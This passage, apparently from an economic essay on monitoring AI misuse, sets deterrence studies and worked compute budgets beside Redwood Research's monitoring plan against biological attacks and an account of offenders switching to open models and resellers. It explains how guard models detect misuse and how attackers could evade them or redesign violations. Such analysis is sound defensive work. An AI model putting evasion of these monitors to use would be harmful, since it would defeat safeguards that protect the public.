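The sample has to be large. Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the guard models miss a fifth of those. To find 100 misses, the provider would have to check about five million unflagged exchanges. At an illustrative one cent per check, this would cost $50,000. A large provider could easily afford that if an automated monitor did most of the reading. Sampling more heavily from riskier groups, as OSHA's program did, would reduce the cost.

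Random checks of this kind deter few people directly, but they let the provider measure d. Without them, a fall in flags could mean either that users are behaving better or that the guard models are missing more.

### Certainty and severity

Eide (1997), in *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, surveyed statistical studies of ordinary crime and concluded that most of them found that likelier punishment deters crime and, to a lesser degree, so does harsher punishment. The survey is nearly 30 years old, and most of its studies compared places or people that differed in many ways besides enforcement.

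Such comparisons can mislead because a city with a lot of crime may hire more police, which makes policing look ineffective. Poor records can have the opposite effect. If the police fail to record some thefts, the recorded crime rate falls and the share of recorded thefts they solve rises, so better detection seems to have reduced crime. Experiments like the Danish one avoid both problems because they select at random who faces more enforcement.

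There are still good reasons to expect certainty to matter more than severity. Eide points out that criminals often gain immediately, while punishment comes later and may stretch over many years. Someone who cares little about the distant future will see little difference between a 10-year sentence and a 15-year one. This reason is weaker for AI users because a ban takes effect at once, but it still applies to the length of a suspension, because a user who could replace the account tomorrow has little reason to care whether the suspension lasts one year or two.

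Regulators may also impose harsh penalties less often. The researchers in Gujarat compare the regulator's approach to impounding the cars of one in every hundred speeding drivers. They suggest that the penalties may be so rare because they are harsh, and recommend milder ones that the regulator would impose more consistently. This weakens Becker's case for heavy fines, because s can fall when f rises.

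A provider might face the same problem with its business customers. Suppose cutting off a whole company would cost it $100,000, but reviewers are reluctant to do this and do it for only 1% of confirmed violations. The average penalty per confirmed violation is then $1,000. If reviewers instead imposed a week's suspension, costing the company $5,000, for 80% of confirmed violations, the average penalty would be $4,000.

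A provider should not always prefer to spend money on certainty. The studies in Eide's survey mostly concern crimes that can lead to prison, where a slightly higher chance of capture is a serious matter. With a penalty of $50, greater certainty has little value, because raising the chance of a ban from 10% to 100% would add only $45 to the expected penalty.

Eide also describes models in which people divide their time between legal and illegal work. A small increase in risk affects people who do some of each, but may not deter those who have specialized in crime. This suggests that monitoring AI outputs will deter an office worker who occasionally breaks the rules more easily than a full-time fraud ring. The number of violations could then fall by much more than the harm.

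### How far the results carry over to AI users

The people in these experiments were in a different position from most AI users, though not always in the way one might expect.

| Who faces the check | What they can lose | Can they switch to another enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| Danish taxpayer | The unpaid tax and, rarely, a fine | Only by moving abroad |
| Indonesian village official | Reputation, the stolen money and perhaps an election; prosecution is rare | No |
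| Factory in Gujarat | Usually nothing; for extreme pollution, possibly a shutdown | Only by moving the factory |
| AI user | The account, or the cost of replacing it | Yes |

A tax authority knows whom it is auditing. Danish taxpayers file with the same authority every year, and the penalty rises if they repeatedly underreport the same item, so specific deterrence has time to work. An AI provider may know only an account, not who is behind it, so the Danish results apply better to verified professionals and companies than to anonymous free users.

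Taxpayers also can't easily switch to a more lenient authority, so displacement is less likely to be mistaken for deterrence in the Danish figures than in an AI provider's.

The difference in penalties is less clear-cut. Fines were rare in Denmark because inspectors found it hard to distinguish fraud from honest mistakes, so taxpayers usually only had to pay the missing tax. Audits still increased reported income, which is encouraging for a provider that can't impose fines. But paying the tax removes the whole gain from evasion, while a ban removes the gain from misuse only if it comes before the user has what they wanted. Someone who already has a working phishing kit keeps it after losing the account. The Danish evidence is therefore most relevant to long campaigns that the provider can interrupt.

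The Indonesian auditors also announced their findings in front of the officials' neighbors, whereas normally only the user and the provider know about a ban. Other people find out only if the user complains online or the provider publishes the case. A private ban may deter the person who receives it but does little to deter others.

The Indonesian officials found another way to benefit from the roads. The auditors didn't check whom a project employed, and relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Olken finds some evidence that this was favoritism, though he also considers whether officials wanted workers they could trust. An AI provider that monitors one subject closely might likewise see misuse grow in a subject it monitors less. Counting violations only in the first subject would then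 overstate the benefit of monitoring.

Finally, people in the experiments had some idea of what a check involved. A Danish taxpayer who reads that an audit is certain can imagine an inspector going through the accounts. An AI provider that says "We monitor all conversations" also promises that a check is certain, but it doesn't tell users how often its guard models recognize a violation or what happens next. Users who have broken the rules for months without consequences may reasonably conclude that the models rarely recognize violations and that little happens when they do.

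### Announcing the monitoring or hiding it

A provider that hides its monitoring wastes some of its deterrent value. Suppose a truthful announcement raises a user's estimate of the detection probability from 10% to 30%. The expected penalty rises from $100 to $300 for a professional who would lose $1,000, and from $5 to $15 for someone who would lose $50. The announcement costs almost nothing and requires no extra compute.

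An announcement can also backfire, because a user who believed the chance was 50% would feel safer after reading that it is 30%. The provider doesn't have to publish the number, but it shouldn't publish a false one, which would deceive honest customers and probably stop working once users compared their experiences. In Indonesia, the auditors visited one village in each participating subdistrict early on to show that the threat was real. A provider could do something similar by regularly publishing how many accounts it bans and for what kinds of misuse, along with details of a few cases.

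Anthropic's dispute with researchers in June 2026 over Fable 5's silent downgrades shows a different drawback of secrecy. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that after the protests, Anthropic decided to make flagged requests visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and to give API customers a reason for any refusal. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff."

Hiding downgrades has the advantage of making gaps in the guard model's coverage harder to find. If downgrades come with a visible notice, users know when the guard model has reacted and may conclude from the lack of a notice that it hasn't. If downgrades are silent, users don't have that information, at least until someone notices that the answers have become worse.

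But they also leave honest users with poor answers and no explanation. A researcher might blame the model, repeat the work or rely on a bad result, and can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Many of the requests in this dispute were presumably legitimate, so telling users looks like the better choice. Temporary silence is easier to justify when investigators are following a suspected criminal group and early notice would end the investigation.

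Danish practice suggests a middle course for checks that happen after a conversation. The tax authority announced its audits in general terms, but taxpayers usually heard about an individual audit only if it found a possible problem. A provider can likewise publish what it monitors and what the penalties are, and notify users when it restricts them, without revealing the scores at which its guard models react or which conversations it has reviewed and cleared. This doesn't work as well for blocking, because users can infer from the lack of a notice that the check didn't catch them.

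### Measuring deterrence on an AI service

None of these experiments involved users of an AI service. The number of accounts a provider bans doesn't measure deterrence either, because it leaves out people who decide against a fraud because of the monitoring. The nearly eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 could reflect more misuse, better detection, broader rules or a wave of automated sign-ups, and it could have occurred whether deterrence was strong or absent.

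Comparing warned users with unwarned ones doesn't isolate the effect of warnings, because those who receive them were probably more likely to break the rules in the first place. To measure the effect, the provider would have to take a group of users with similar records and choose at random which of them to warn. It could limit the trial to minor violations, so that no serious offender goes without a response.

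The provider could also copy the Danish letter experiment. It might tell one random group that it will review all their activity over the next month, tell another that it will review half of the group, and tell a third nothing. It would then have to carry out the reviews. Comparing the groups would show whether users respond to the size of the risk or only to being reminded of it, which would help the provider decide whether to spend money on compute or on messages.

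Such trials would need many users. Suppose that 1% of users would normally commit a violation during the month and that a warning reduces this to 0.9%. The provider would need about 150,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one user in 10,000 would normally commit a violation, detecting the same proportional reduction would require about 15 million users per group. The largest providers have enough users even for this, but an outside researcher would need their cooperation.

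Users also talk to each other, so a warning to one may affect others. Olken assigned audits by subdistrict because officials in neighboring villages might have worried that the auditors would visit them too. A provider could likewise randomize whole organizations or regions, but it would then need an even larger sample.

The hardest part would be measuring violations. If the provider counts them with the same guard models whose deterrent effect it is testing, it can't tell whether a warning makes users behave better or only makes them more careful to avoid detection. Olken avoided this problem by sending his own engineers to dig up the roads. Similarly, the provider would need to conduct a separate, more thorough review of a random sample of conversations from every group, whether or not a guard model had flagged them. It would also need to track users across accounts where it can, since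 a warned user who continues under a new name has not been deterred.

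## Blocking, banning and deterring compared in a worked budget

Audit experiments measure deterrence, but monitoring can reduce harm even if it deters nobody. Suppose a fraudster plans ten campaigns in a year. If a guard model catches the first one halfway through, blocking it prevents part of the harm. If the provider then bans the fraudster and the ban holds, incapacitation prevents all the harm from the other nine.

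Deterrence works only if users fear the penalty. Blocking works even on users who have never heard of guard models, and a ban works even on users who don't care about being banned, as long as they can't get back in. If a replacement account costs $5, a ban doesn't keep the user out or deter anyone.

### When a ban works without fear

Suppose the fraudster plans ten campaigns, ignores the risk, and has a 10% chance of being detected each time, but always finishes the campaign before the provider finds out. A permanent ban then stops the fraudster after about 6.5 campaigns on average. If each campaign does $2,000 of harm, the ban prevents about $7,000 of harm. If the fraudster had planned only one campaign, the ban would prevent nothing.

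*A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014) shows that incapacitation can be the best policy even for people whom a larger budget would deter. In one example, people live for two periods and can commit a crime in each. A crime brings them 10 and does 100 of harm, and each period in prison costs the prisoner 20 and the state 5. Detecting half of all crimes would deter everyone. Detecting 20% would deter only the young, who have two periods of freedom to lose, and anything less would deter nobody.

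Suppose it costs 1 to detect 10% of crimes, 88 to detect 20% and 179 to detect half. Society's total losses are then 177, 178 and 179 respectively. The state does best to catch 10% of young offenders and imprison them for both periods, so that they can't commit a second crime. The margins are thin because Shavell chose the numbers to show that this result is possible. More generally, imprisonment can do better than deterrence because it prevents an offender's next crime however unlikely the capture was, whereas deterrence fails if the probability of detection is too low.

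A penalty meant to deter should be heavier when detection is less likely. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that the chance of detection doesn't matter when the aim is incapacitation, and that the penalty should last as long as the person's expected harm, minus any gains, exceeds the cost of keeping them out. It gives the loss of a driving license as an example, and an account ban is similar. If a user would probably do $2,000 of harm a year and access is worth $500 a year to them, the provider should keep the ban in place, but if the expected harm is only $100, the ban does more harm than it prevents.

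### Prevention or punishment

Lawmakers face a similar choice between stopping an act and punishing it. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) classifies laws partly by when they intervene. A fence around a reservoir prevents pollution. A fine for running a hotel without sprinklers punishes the act, whether or not there is a fire. A lawsuit after a car accident responds to harm. The AI equivalents are blocking a reply, banning a user for the attempt, and banning a user after a victim reports a fraud.

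Prevention is attractive when offenders are hard to catch or have little to lose, and both are true of anonymous users with throwaway accounts. But prevention can be too expensive. Shavell writes that society could put a police officer in every car to stop bad driving, but this would be "absurdly expensive," so it punishes bad drivers instead. A guard model is much like an officer in every car, but Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1% to compute use. Prevention is therefore much better value for an AI provider than for the traffic police.

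The main argument for waiting is that the enforcer may not know in advance which acts will lead to harm. If the state doesn't know whether someone carrying a gun will threaten anyone, it may do better to punish threats than to ban guns. Shavell suggests that limited knowledge is also why fire regulations require sprinklers but seldom say how much wood a hotel may store in its basement. A provider often can't tell a computer security teacher from a thief when both ask for the same program, and blocking both stops a legitimate use. It makes sense to block requests that hardly anyone would make innocently, and to answer ambiguous ones while watching what the account does next.

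Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a plan of this kind. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious about giving information that the user could misuse. The planned limits on reconstructions of past mass attacks will apply to everyone, whatever their reason for asking.

If the provider punishes users, it should usually punish the attempt. In Shavell's example, an act brings the offender 50 and has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 of harm. If the penalty comes only after harm, it must be at least 500 to deter, and many offenders can't pay that much. If the penalty is certain to follow the act itself, 50 is enough. A weak ban therefore deters more if users are banned for attempts. The provider also doesn't have to trace harm that happens outside its service.

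### A budget for ordinary misuse

A single calculation can show how blocking and deterrence combine. All the figures in it are illustrative.

There are 10,000 possible campaigns a year, each by a different person. Each would do $2,000 of harm, or $20 million altogether. The offenders' gains are spread evenly from zero to $1,000. Serving users costs the provider $100 million a year in compute, so monitoring that uses m% as much compute costs $m million. The chance of detecting a campaign is

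p = 1 − exp(−m)

The provider catches 63% of campaigns at m = 1, 86% at m = 2 and 95% at m = 3. Every additional 0.7% of compute halves the share it misses.

A ban that costs the user f dollars deters a fraction pf/1000 of potential offenders. When the provider detects a campaign, it averts a share b of the harm by cutting the campaign short. (This b has nothing to do with Becker's.) The total loss in millions of dollars is

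L = 20(1 − pf/1000)(1 − bp) + m

The first bracket is the share of campaigns that go ahead, the second is the share of their harm that still happens, and m is the cost of monitoring. The next table shows the value of m that minimizes the loss for each of two penalties, with and without blocking.

| Harm averted on detection | Penalty | Best monitoring budget | Detection probability | Campaigns attempted | Total loss |
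|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | $20.0 million |
| None | $500 | 2.3% | 90% | 5,500 | $13.3 million |
| 80% | $50 | 2.7% | 94% | 9,532 | $7.5 million |
| 80% | $500 | 2.4% | 91% | 5,439 | $5.4 million |

With a $50 ban and no blocking, the first dollar of monitoring prevents exactly one dollar of harm and every later dollar prevents less, so monitoring isn't worth buying. With blocking, the monitoring budget for the same ban is the largest in the table, even though monitoring deters fewer than 5% of offenders. Adding blocking to a $50 ban also reduces the loss far more than raising the penalty to $500 without blocking.

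### Why a heavier penalty can mean less monitoring

Raising the penalty from $50 to $500 increases the best monitoring budget from zero to 2.3% if there is no blocking, but reduces it from 2.7% to 2.4% if there is.

Suppose a provider already detects 90% of campaigns. Detecting one more percentage point would cost about $100,000 in compute. The table shows roughly how much harm that extra point would prevent.

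| Harm averted on detection | Penalty | Prevented by deterrence | Prevented by blocking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| None | $500 | $100,000 | 0 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $50 | $2,800 | $152,800 | $155,600 |
| 80% | $500 | $28,000 | $88,000 | $116,000 |

In the rows without blocking, the heavier penalty multiplies the deterrent value of each detection by ten. With blocking, it still multiplies that value by ten, but each person who gives up saves only $560 instead of $2,000, because monitoring would have averted 72% of the harm from their campaign anyway. The heavier penalty also deters almost half of the offenders, which leaves fewer campaigns to block. As a result, blocking loses $64,800 of its value, while deterrence gains only $25,200.

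The turning point has a simple form. If φ = f/1000, the harm prevented by a small increase in p, per unit of p, is

20[φ(1 − bp) + b(1 − φp)]

Raising φ increases this expression if bp is below one half and reduces it if bp is above one half. A heavier penalty therefore justifies more monitoring as long as detection averts less than half of the harm that attempted campaigns would do. Beyond that point, blocking and deterrence mostly prevent the same harm. The switch happens at a detection probability of 62.5% when b is 80%, and it never happens when b is 50% or less.

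The heavier penalty still reduces the total loss in both pairs, by $6.7 million without blocking and $2.2 million with it. These figures exclude the extra harm that a $500 penalty does to users whom the provider bans by mistake.

### Changing the harm and the cost

The best budget responds to harm, but slowly.

| Harm per campaign | $50 penalty, no blocking | $500 penalty, no blocking | $50 penalty, 80% averted | $500 penalty, 80% averted |
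|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| $2,000 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| $20,000 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 4.6% |

Where monitoring is already worthwhile at $2,000 of harm, a tenfold increase in harm justifies only about twice as much compute, because another 2.3% is enough to cut missed campaigns by 90%. The $200 row also illustrates the turning point. With so little harm at stake, the provider detects fewer than half of all campaigns, so the heavier penalty raises the budget even with blocking.

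Halving the cost of monitoring has the same effect on the best detection probability as doubling the harm. With a $50 ban and blocking, a provider that pays half as much per unit of compute should increase monitoring from 2.7% to 3.4%, but its spending on monitoring falls from $2.7 million to $1.7 million. If the $50 ban works by deterrence alone, the provider should start monitoring, at 0.7%, when the price of compute halves. A fall in cost can therefore raise or lower spending, depending on whether the provider was already catching most campaigns.

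### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is that blocking also takes away the offender's gain, so someone who expects the provider to cut the campaign short has less reason to begin. If a detected offender loses 80% of the gain as well as the account, a 90% chance of detection and a $50 ban deter about 16% of offenders instead of 4.5%. With a $500 penalty, a 77% chance of detection is enough to deter everyone. The best budget becomes 2.8% with the $50 ban and 1.5% with the $500 penalty, so the heavier penalty saves more compute than before. This deterrence depends on users knowing that the provider is likely to stop them.

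The detection curve also overstates detection, since it approaches 100% as spending rises. If a fifth of campaigns are undetectable by the guard model at any level of spending, the loss with a $50 ban and blocking rises from $7.5 million to $10.4 million. But the best budget falls only slightly, from 2.7% to 2.5%.

Each person in the example runs only one campaign, so bans don't prevent any later ones. The loss excludes offenders' gains and what banned users lose, and both omissions tend to favor more detection. The example assumes that users know the detection probability and respond to it immediately. It also assumes that guard models never flag innocent people, that reviewers cost nothing, and that offenders who give up don't move to another service. These last three assumptions make monitoring look better than it would without them.

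### Harm too large to deter

The example assumes that many offenders have modest gains and lose something if they are banned. A successful biological attack might do $10 billion of harm, and hardly anyone could pay a fine of that size even if detection were certain. Some attackers also expect to die or have a state's protection. Shavell calls people undeterrable if no feasible penalty would outweigh what they hope to gain. Imprisoning them can still be worthwhile, but only to prevent further crimes, and an attacker may plan only one attack.

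The remaining option is to stop the campaign before it succeeds. OpenAI takes the same view in its biology policy, which it describes as "focused on prevention."

Suppose five people a year attempt such an attack with the help of AI, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and no penalty deters any of them. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If detecting an attempt averts 90% of its expected harm, the best budget under the formula is about 6.1%, which gives a detection probability of 99.8%, though a real guard model is unlikely to follow the curve that far. About $51 million of expected harm remains, of which $1 million comes from missed attempts and $50 million from attempts that the provider detects too late.

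Faster action would therefore save more than more accurate detection in this case. If the provider acted soon enough to avert 95% of the harm on detection, it would save another $25 million a year, while a perfect detection rate without faster action would save $1 million.

### Redwood Research's proposal

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is a detailed plan for catching attackers early. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, wrote most of it and first posted it in January 2024. The plan assumes that a determined user can get past any single model's safeguards. It relies instead on attackers having to ask many questions, which Greenblatt estimates at hundreds or possibly thousands.

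The developer would remove biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training data. People who need help with biology would use a separate service that runs a version of the model trained on the removed data. They would have to show identification such as a passport, which would make a second account hard to get and prosecution possible. They might also pay five times the normal price, partly to cover the monitoring.

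Several different guard models would then check the questions and answers on that service. Experts would read the most suspicious exchanges, perhaps 1% of the total, along with some random ones. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the developer would permanently ban the user and refer the case to the FBI. The developer would also permanently ban users caught trying to defeat the safeguards. Because human review takes time, the developer could pause access for users with many exchanges waiting for review.

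These guard models can be quite poor and still catch an attacker. If they send only 5% of an attacker's exchanges to a reviewer, and the attacker needs 100 exchanges, the chance of catching the attacker in time is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The chance of a first catch is 50% within 14 exchanges and 92% within 50.

Greenblatt treats cybercrime differently because thousands of hackers for hire already exist, so he expects AI to do damage mainly by making their work cheaper. He suggests that keeping damage below $100 million might require keeping harmful exchanges below about 100,000, whereas in biology a few hundred could be too many. So cybercrime is closer to the ordinary budget above, where a provider can tolerate some misses. It is also harder to isolate, because the main model needs to be good at programming.

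Parts of the plan now exist. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verified identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Vetted institutions can get the fuller answers OpenAI had planned for them through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, where OpenAI still monitors users and blocks help with weapons. In cybersecurity, where Greenblatt doubted that identity checks would be possible for every customer, OpenAI requires them for its most sensitive capabilities. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members have also needed a physical security key since September 2026, which makes it harder for others to use a vetted account.

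Referral has been the weaker part in practice. According to 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*, OpenAI suspended the accounts of the users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, but it did not notify investigators. Greenblatt's plan would have referred users to the FBI if their questions gave evidence of a planned attack.

### Objections to the proposal

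The plan depends most on how many exchanges an attacker needs. If each exchange carries a 5% chance of being caught, the total chance is 79% for an attacker who needs 30 exchanges, 40% for one who needs ten, and 5% for one who needs a single exchange. Greenblatt doubts that a few good answers would help much with a biological weapon, but says he isn't a biosecurity expert and calls this a possible crux. Clymer and colleagues, who developed a related approach in 2025, concede that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can do significant harm.

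More capable models make this objection stronger. In the comments on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, the original forum version of the proposal, one reader argues that a model better than human experts might give away something dangerous in a handful of answers. It would also attract governments, which have little reason to attack a model that is no better than the scientists they already employ. Greenblatt replies that by then AI may have transformed the world in other ways, and that a human could screen every request to a narrow system for designing drugs or viruses. The second point is more useful, but humans couldn't screen every request to a general model with hundreds of millions of users.

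The evidence on current AI capabilities is mixed. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* cites a virology test on which a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored at the 100th percentile of human experts, and a laboratory trial in which AI helped with particular tasks but did not significantly improve success across the whole process. If practical work remains the main obstacle, attackers will probably need many exchanges to solve problems as they arise, which favors the plan.

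Greenblatt also considers the case of many attackers. If 200 people try and each has a 99.4% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. He proposes shutting down the biology service, or making monitoring much more reliable, once more than three FBI investigations are open. This works well if attackers arrive one after another, because the first few cases trigger the response long before the two-hundredth attempt, but it works badly if they all begin in the same month or the FBI is slow to open cases.

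The 99.4% figure also holds only if misses are independent. If one attacker in 50 knows a method that evades all the guard models, the provider can catch at most 98% of attackers, however many exchanges each one needs. Using different kinds of guard models makes such a method harder to find but doesn't rule it out. Greenblatt would test the system by asking several red teams to get through about 50 varied requests without detection.

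Clymer and colleagues ask how much time the developer would have to respond if someone published such a method. Their model measures safeguards, including bans, by how much time they add to an attack. If a novice could get the necessary answers in ten days without safeguards and the safeguards add 40 days, anyone who would give up after a month fails. This works even if the attacker doesn't fear a penalty. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit after the safeguards collapse, because novices need time to carry out an attack, so a developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month is fast enough. The three months come from invented inputs, though, and an attacker who was nearly finished when the method appeared would need much less time.

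Spending more compute on monitoring doesn't help with a model that anyone can download. Greenblatt accepts this and says that developers shouldn't release such models if they make biological weapons substantially easier to build. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* likewise suggests stricter conditions for releasing a model's weights than for offering it as a service. It also recommends controls on the physical steps of an attack, such as ordering DNA or buying specialized equipment, which would work whichever model the attacker used. Some of the money for preventing a biological attack may therefore do more good if spent on controls at DNA suppliers than on a guard model.

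## Displacement and adaptation by offenders

Most offenders have some alternative to a monitored model, such as a capable downloaded model, another provider, a reseller or doing the work by hand. The best of these limits what monitoring can achieve, because offenders will switch to it once the monitored model becomes more trouble to use.

Suppose a fraudster expects to make $1,000 with a monitored model and $900 with a downloaded one. Once the expected penalty exceeds $100, the fraudster switches, and raising it further has no effect. In the enforcement model, people offend if their gain g exceeds the expected penalty pf. If an unmonitored alternative brings a gain of g₂, they use the monitored service only when

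g − g₂ > pf

Offenders still offend somewhere as long as g₂ is above zero. A better alternative makes it easier for a provider to drive offenders away, but it also reduces the harm the provider prevents by doing so.

### Musser's propagandists

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, calculated this limit for a propaganda operation that needs millions of short social media posts. The operation can pay people to write the posts or to check drafts from a language model. Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a human-written post costs 44 cents on average.

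Musser assumed that checking a draft is two to ten times as fast as writing a post. Let c be the cost of generating and checking one draft, and u the share of drafts that are good enough to use. A usable post costs c/u. At the averages of Musser's ranges, c is about ten cents, most of it labor. If 75% of drafts are usable, a post costs about 13 cents, and the operation saves about $3 million over ten million posts.

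Monitoring adds to this cost. The provider detects each draft with probability λ and cuts off the account, and the operation then pays a replacement cost P. Musser set P at between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average, and thought even this might be generous. A usable post now costs

(c + λP)/u

Musser found that monitoring has little effect if the detection rate is below about 0.1% per output. Between 0.1% and 1%, it adds a growing cost that is similar for good and mediocre models. The added cost cancels the saving between 1% and 10%, and by 10% the operation has no incentive to use the model. If 75% of drafts are usable, the operation switches back to human writers at a detection rate of about 4%, with a 95% range of 0.9% to 12%.

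Ten million posts require about 13 million drafts, so at a detection rate of 0.1% the provider would detect the operation about 13,000 times. The provider is thus practically certain to detect such a campaign at least once. But getting around the resulting bans would cost the operation only about $91,000, or less than one cent per post, so near-certain detection achieves very little here.

### Adding a downloadable model

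Now suppose the operation could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without monitoring. Let u₁ be the usable share of drafts for the monitored model and u₂ the share for the open one. If drafts from both cost the same to generate and check, the monitored model is cheaper as long as (c + λP)/u₁ < c/u₂, which rearranges to

λP < c(u₁ − u₂)/u₂

The left side is the expected penalty per draft. The right side is the cost of a draft multiplied by the monitored model's proportional advantage. If the open model is 90% as good, that advantage is 11%, so the operation will tolerate an expected penalty of only about one cent per draft. A detection rate of roughly 0.2% is enough to make it switch to the open model, and any higher rate adds nothing more to its costs. Musser concludes that monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts in this case,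 provided more than half of each model's drafts are usable.

The next table applies the formula to the average values, with 75% of the monitored model's drafts usable.

| Next-best option | Its cost per usable post | Most that monitoring can add over ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 44 cents | $3.1 million |
| Open model 90% as good | 15 cents | $150,000 |
| Open model equally good | 13 cents | 0 |

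Musser's sensitivity analysis gives a higher limit of $740,000 when the usable shares are 75% and 70%. This is hard to reconcile with the inequality, which gives about $95,000 at average values. Both figures are far below the $3 million limit that applies when human writers are the only alternative.

Switching to an open model has a fixed cost, so small offenders may stay on the monitored service, where the provider can block them, while large operations leave. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operation can spend $600 to adapt an open model to match the quality of a monitored model whose detection rate is 0.1%. This pays off only if the operation needs more than about 130,000 outputs.

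Offenders also don't always choose the cheapest option. Musser notes that networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently by accident, even though adapting an open model would have been cheaper for all but small campaigns. Monitoring can therefore have more influence than the model predicts, because offenders may stay with a service out of habit or convenience. The estimates also leave out the cost of running the fake accounts that publish the posts, which may exceed the cost of writing the posts.

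### The outside option in 2026

Musser's prices and models are now out of date. The most powerful model in the analysis was GPT-4, which cost $60 per million tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that this model from the Chinese company Moonshot costs $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4.

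An index score doesn't measure the share of usable drafts. Either model can presumably write an acceptable social media post almost every time, so u₁ and u₂ are nearly equal and the limit in Musser's model is close to zero. An operation that skips human checking has even less reason to use the monitored model. The output tokens for a 40-token post would cost 0.08 cents with Opus 5.5 and 0.04 cents with Kimi.

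For harder tasks, the gap between open and closed models still matters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures it as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects similar estimates in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests hacking skills, including on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

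| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model, general ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open model, cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two leading open models, cyber ability | 4–7 months |

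*How far behind are open models?* found that open models trail the frontier by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. The gap is wider for offenders with ordinary hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Someone who rents a larger open model from a hosting company avoids that delay, but the company may monitor their use.

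Hackers have little financial reason to stay with closed models. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open model with similar cyber skills, on tasks that both always solved. It put the cost per task at $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. For an older pair, the costs were $12.50 for the closed model and $0.28 for the open one.

The value of monitoring a given capability declines as open models catch up, because an attacker needs only one open model that can do the job. Epoch AI reports that the open model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, so an attacker can already get such attacks without a monitored service. A provider should therefore usually shift its monitoring compute toward capabilities that its newest model has and no downloadable model does.

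### Resold access

Some users reach closed models through resellers, who run accounts with the provider and sell access. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes a market in which Chinese developers buy access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price. It also cites a February 2026 Anthropic report about a single network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

Resale weakens bans because the penalty falls on the reseller. If an account that costs $50 to replace serves 100 buyers, a ban costs 50 cents per buyer. Resale also mixes many people's exchanges in one account, which makes it harder to link those from the same campaign. But the exchanges still pass through the provider's guard models, so blocking works as well on a reseller's customers as on anyone else. The provider can't ban or block offenders who run a downloaded model.

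Resold access is also a worse deal than it appears. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* warns that buyers may get a different model from the one advertised, and that some sellers harvest their prompts. An offender who wants secrecy may prefer a worse model that runs privately. But many buyers have no harmful purpose. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that some just want a bargain and that many are in China, where the services are unavailable. Closing a resale network may therefore stop less misuse than one would expect from the number of accounts.

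Offenders use both open models and illegal resellers of API access. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." This is consistent with displacement, but the attackers may have chosen these options for their price and never used a monitored account.

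### Offenders who redesign the violation

An offender can also stay on the monitored service and adapt. The monitoring budget depends less on the method of adaptation than on how much effort or money it takes the offender and how quickly the provider counters it.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models adaptation by offenders as a game between a regulator and a firm. The regulator commits to a detection technology, and the firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes the violation, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. Because penalties are limited, the game has three possible equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. The firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognizes it, or keep redesigning.

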